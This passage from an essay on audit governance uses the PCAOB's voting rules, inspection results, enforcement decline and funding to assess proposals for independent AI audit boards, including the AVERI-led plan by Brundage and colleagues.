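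Two accountants who vote together need the support of one other member. As an invented example, suppose that each of the other three favours a lenient result 20% of the time, independently. At least one of them will do so with probability

$$1-0.8^3 \approx 0.49.$$

If five members voted independently and each was lenient 20% of the time, a majority would be lenient in only about 6% of cases. A minority that always votes together can therefore have much more influence than its share of seats suggests. There is no evidence that the PCAOB's accountants vote together in this way.

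The rule also limits seats by professional licence rather than by ties to audit firms, so a lawyer who had spent a career advising those firms could take one of the three other seats. AI has no equivalent licence, so a similar rule for developers would need to specify whether it covered former employees, shareholders and contractors.

### What the audit board's inspections show

The law requires the PCAOB to publish its inspections of firms that audit public companies, so outsiders can examine them. The main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports these rates for the six largest firms.

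| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

George Kramer, who worked in the board's legal office for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved this much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation explains their combined fall from 20% to 8%. He suspects that the board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, removed findings that the staff had proposed. Firms see a draft report and have 30 days to challenge it. The four reports' dates are also spread over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date.

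Kramer admits that this explanation bases one speculation on another. EY attributes the lower rates to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The board also selects most of the audits it inspects based on risk, so the rates could have fallen because it selected different audits. A calculation about random variation would not detect that.

Inspectors still find plenty of faults. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that 66% of inspected brokerage audits fell short in 2025, down from more than 75%. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that staff also found improvement across a broad range of firms. But the Big Four's deficiency rate fell by about 60%, proportionally more than BDO's or Grant Thornton's. The largest firms had the most money to spend on better audits and probably the most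 political influence, so their results fit both explanations.

Enforcement fell sharply after the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, asked the audit board's chair, Erica Williams, to resign in 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) reports that the board completed 28 auditing cases that year before she left in July and five afterwards. The board imposed over 98% of the year's penalties while Williams was chair.

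The number of accountants on the board can't explain this, because the two-of-five rule did not change. The SEC appoints the members. In *Statement on Commencement of Appointment Process for Five Public Company Accounting Oversight*, Atkins (2025) invited applications for all five seats at once, and the SEC eventually replaced all but one member. In CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026), an adviser to an audit software company said that dismissing board members was almost "a rite of passage" for new SEC chairs. The House of Representatives had also voted to abolish the board, but the Senate dropped that provision.

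The board has since become more active in at least one respect. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes its largest mass revocation, in November 2026. At least 93 of the 97 firms must have been outside the Big Four, so the number is little evidence of how the board treats the largest firms. The board also set up five specialist enforcement units that month, including one for global network firms, according to *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026).

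### Using developers' knowledge without giving them control

The simplest way to use developers' knowledge without giving them control is to let them advise but not vote. The PCAOB appoints outsiders to two advisory groups, one for investors and one for standards and emerging issues (PCAOB, 2026). It also created an Inspections Modernization Council in July. The council will advise on changes to inspections, according to *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* (Ellis, 2026). Advisers can still win concessions, as the European code of practice showed, so a body should publish the advice it receives.

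Recusal keeps a member out of particular decisions while letting the body use that member's knowledge in others. It works only if people can tell that it happened. The PCAOB's current chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and his chief of staff both used to work for EY, as did the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on firms' appeals. Kramer notes that the board's ethics rules don't make clear whether the first two would have to withdraw if EY challenged a finding, and neither agency has said whether anyone did. Nobody has shown that any of the three helped EY, but EY had the steepest fall in its rate, and publishing recusals would have shown whether they took part in decisions about the firm.

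The law also requires an accountant to wait five years after leaving practice before becoming chair. PCAOB (2026) reports that Logothetis retired from EY in 2019 after 40 years, so he satisfied the rule, but he still faced questions about his independence. In AI, such a wait would exclude more expertise, since anyone who left a developer five years ago left before ChatGPT existed. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. They would let recent employees do narrow technical work under an independent lead auditor if a long wait would exclude too many people.

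Pooled funding prevents any single regulated company from punishing an overseer by stopping payment, but it doesn't protect the overseer from the government that controls the pool. Public companies and broker-dealers pay for the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so the audit firms it inspects don't choose how much it receives. The SEC, however, approves the budget, and an appeals court opinion published by FindLaw calls the SEC's authority over the board "extraordinary". After a 9% budget cut, the fee fell by 18.4% to $306 million, and Ellis reports that board members' salaries fell by roughly half.

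Publishing votes and objections makes leniency easier to detect, as the New York records did. ANSI requires standards writers to show each unresolved objection to the whole body, whose members can then change their votes. The PCAOB publishes its findings but not its members' votes on changing them, so Kramer could identify an improbable improvement but not anyone responsible for it. Some evidence suggests that naming individuals helps. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. But naming members also risks making strict ones targets, as in New York.

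The best evidence on letting someone other than the evaluated company choose the evaluator comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had others check a sample of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so we can't tell how much random assignment contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure than a model's dangerous abilities, and assigning AI evaluators at random would achieve little if only two or three were qualified.

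### Proposals for AI audit boards

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed standards for auditing AI go out of date too quickly. ChatGPT, for example, gained a new underlying model, image input and image generation in less than a year. The paper proposes a standing board that would keep revising audit methods. Developers would take part in the board but not control it.

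Under the proposal, auditors would examine both a company's finished products and how it builds and manages its models. They would report a safety failure even if the company had already fixed it, because fixing one failure quickly doesn't show that the company can prevent the next. Confidentiality agreements would be public, so readers would know what auditors weren't allowed to disclose.

Manheim and colleagues want companies involved partly because people are more likely to adopt safety practices they helped to develop. This is plausible, but the support comes mainly from comparisons with aviation, nuclear power and accounting. The paper also gives no formula for dividing the seats, and the division of seats caused much of the trouble in St. Paul and New York. The proposed board would include auditors, who might want to keep developers as clients. Manheim and colleagues concede that a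 board would not solve capture by itself.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026) summarises its aim as stopping AI companies from grading "their own homework". The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. In *Scaling Laws*, Brundage argues for auditing whole companies instead of single models, which would also cover models used only internally (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

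Under the AVERI-led proposal by Brundage and colleagues, private auditors would examine the developers, and a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Many of the non-profit's board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and government would give final approval to its standards. Developers could correct factual errors in draft audit reports, but the auditors would record their objections.

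The proposal also defines four levels of confidence in an audit. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which requires more access and less reliance on the company's word, is a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible, so even a fully independent accredited auditor might be unable to rule out that a company had deceived it.

Auditors may also depend too heavily on a few clients for their income. Financial regulators often worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. If all clients paid equally, an auditor would need at least ten to stay within the 10% limit and seven to stay within the 15% limit, and it might not be able to sign up that many leading developers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take other work. They also wanted progress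 by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that test AI models, so they too have an interest in how this market develops.

A body modeled on the PCAOB could be vulnerable to political takeover, since one administration replaced nearly the whole PCAOB board and cut its budget within about a year. Brundage and colleagues would guard against this by drawing money from several sources and letting several governments appoint and remove board members. That would make a sudden takeover harder, but the governments would first have to agree on who should serve. Until at least one of those governments passed a law, the new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation but could not make a developer hire an accredited auditor.
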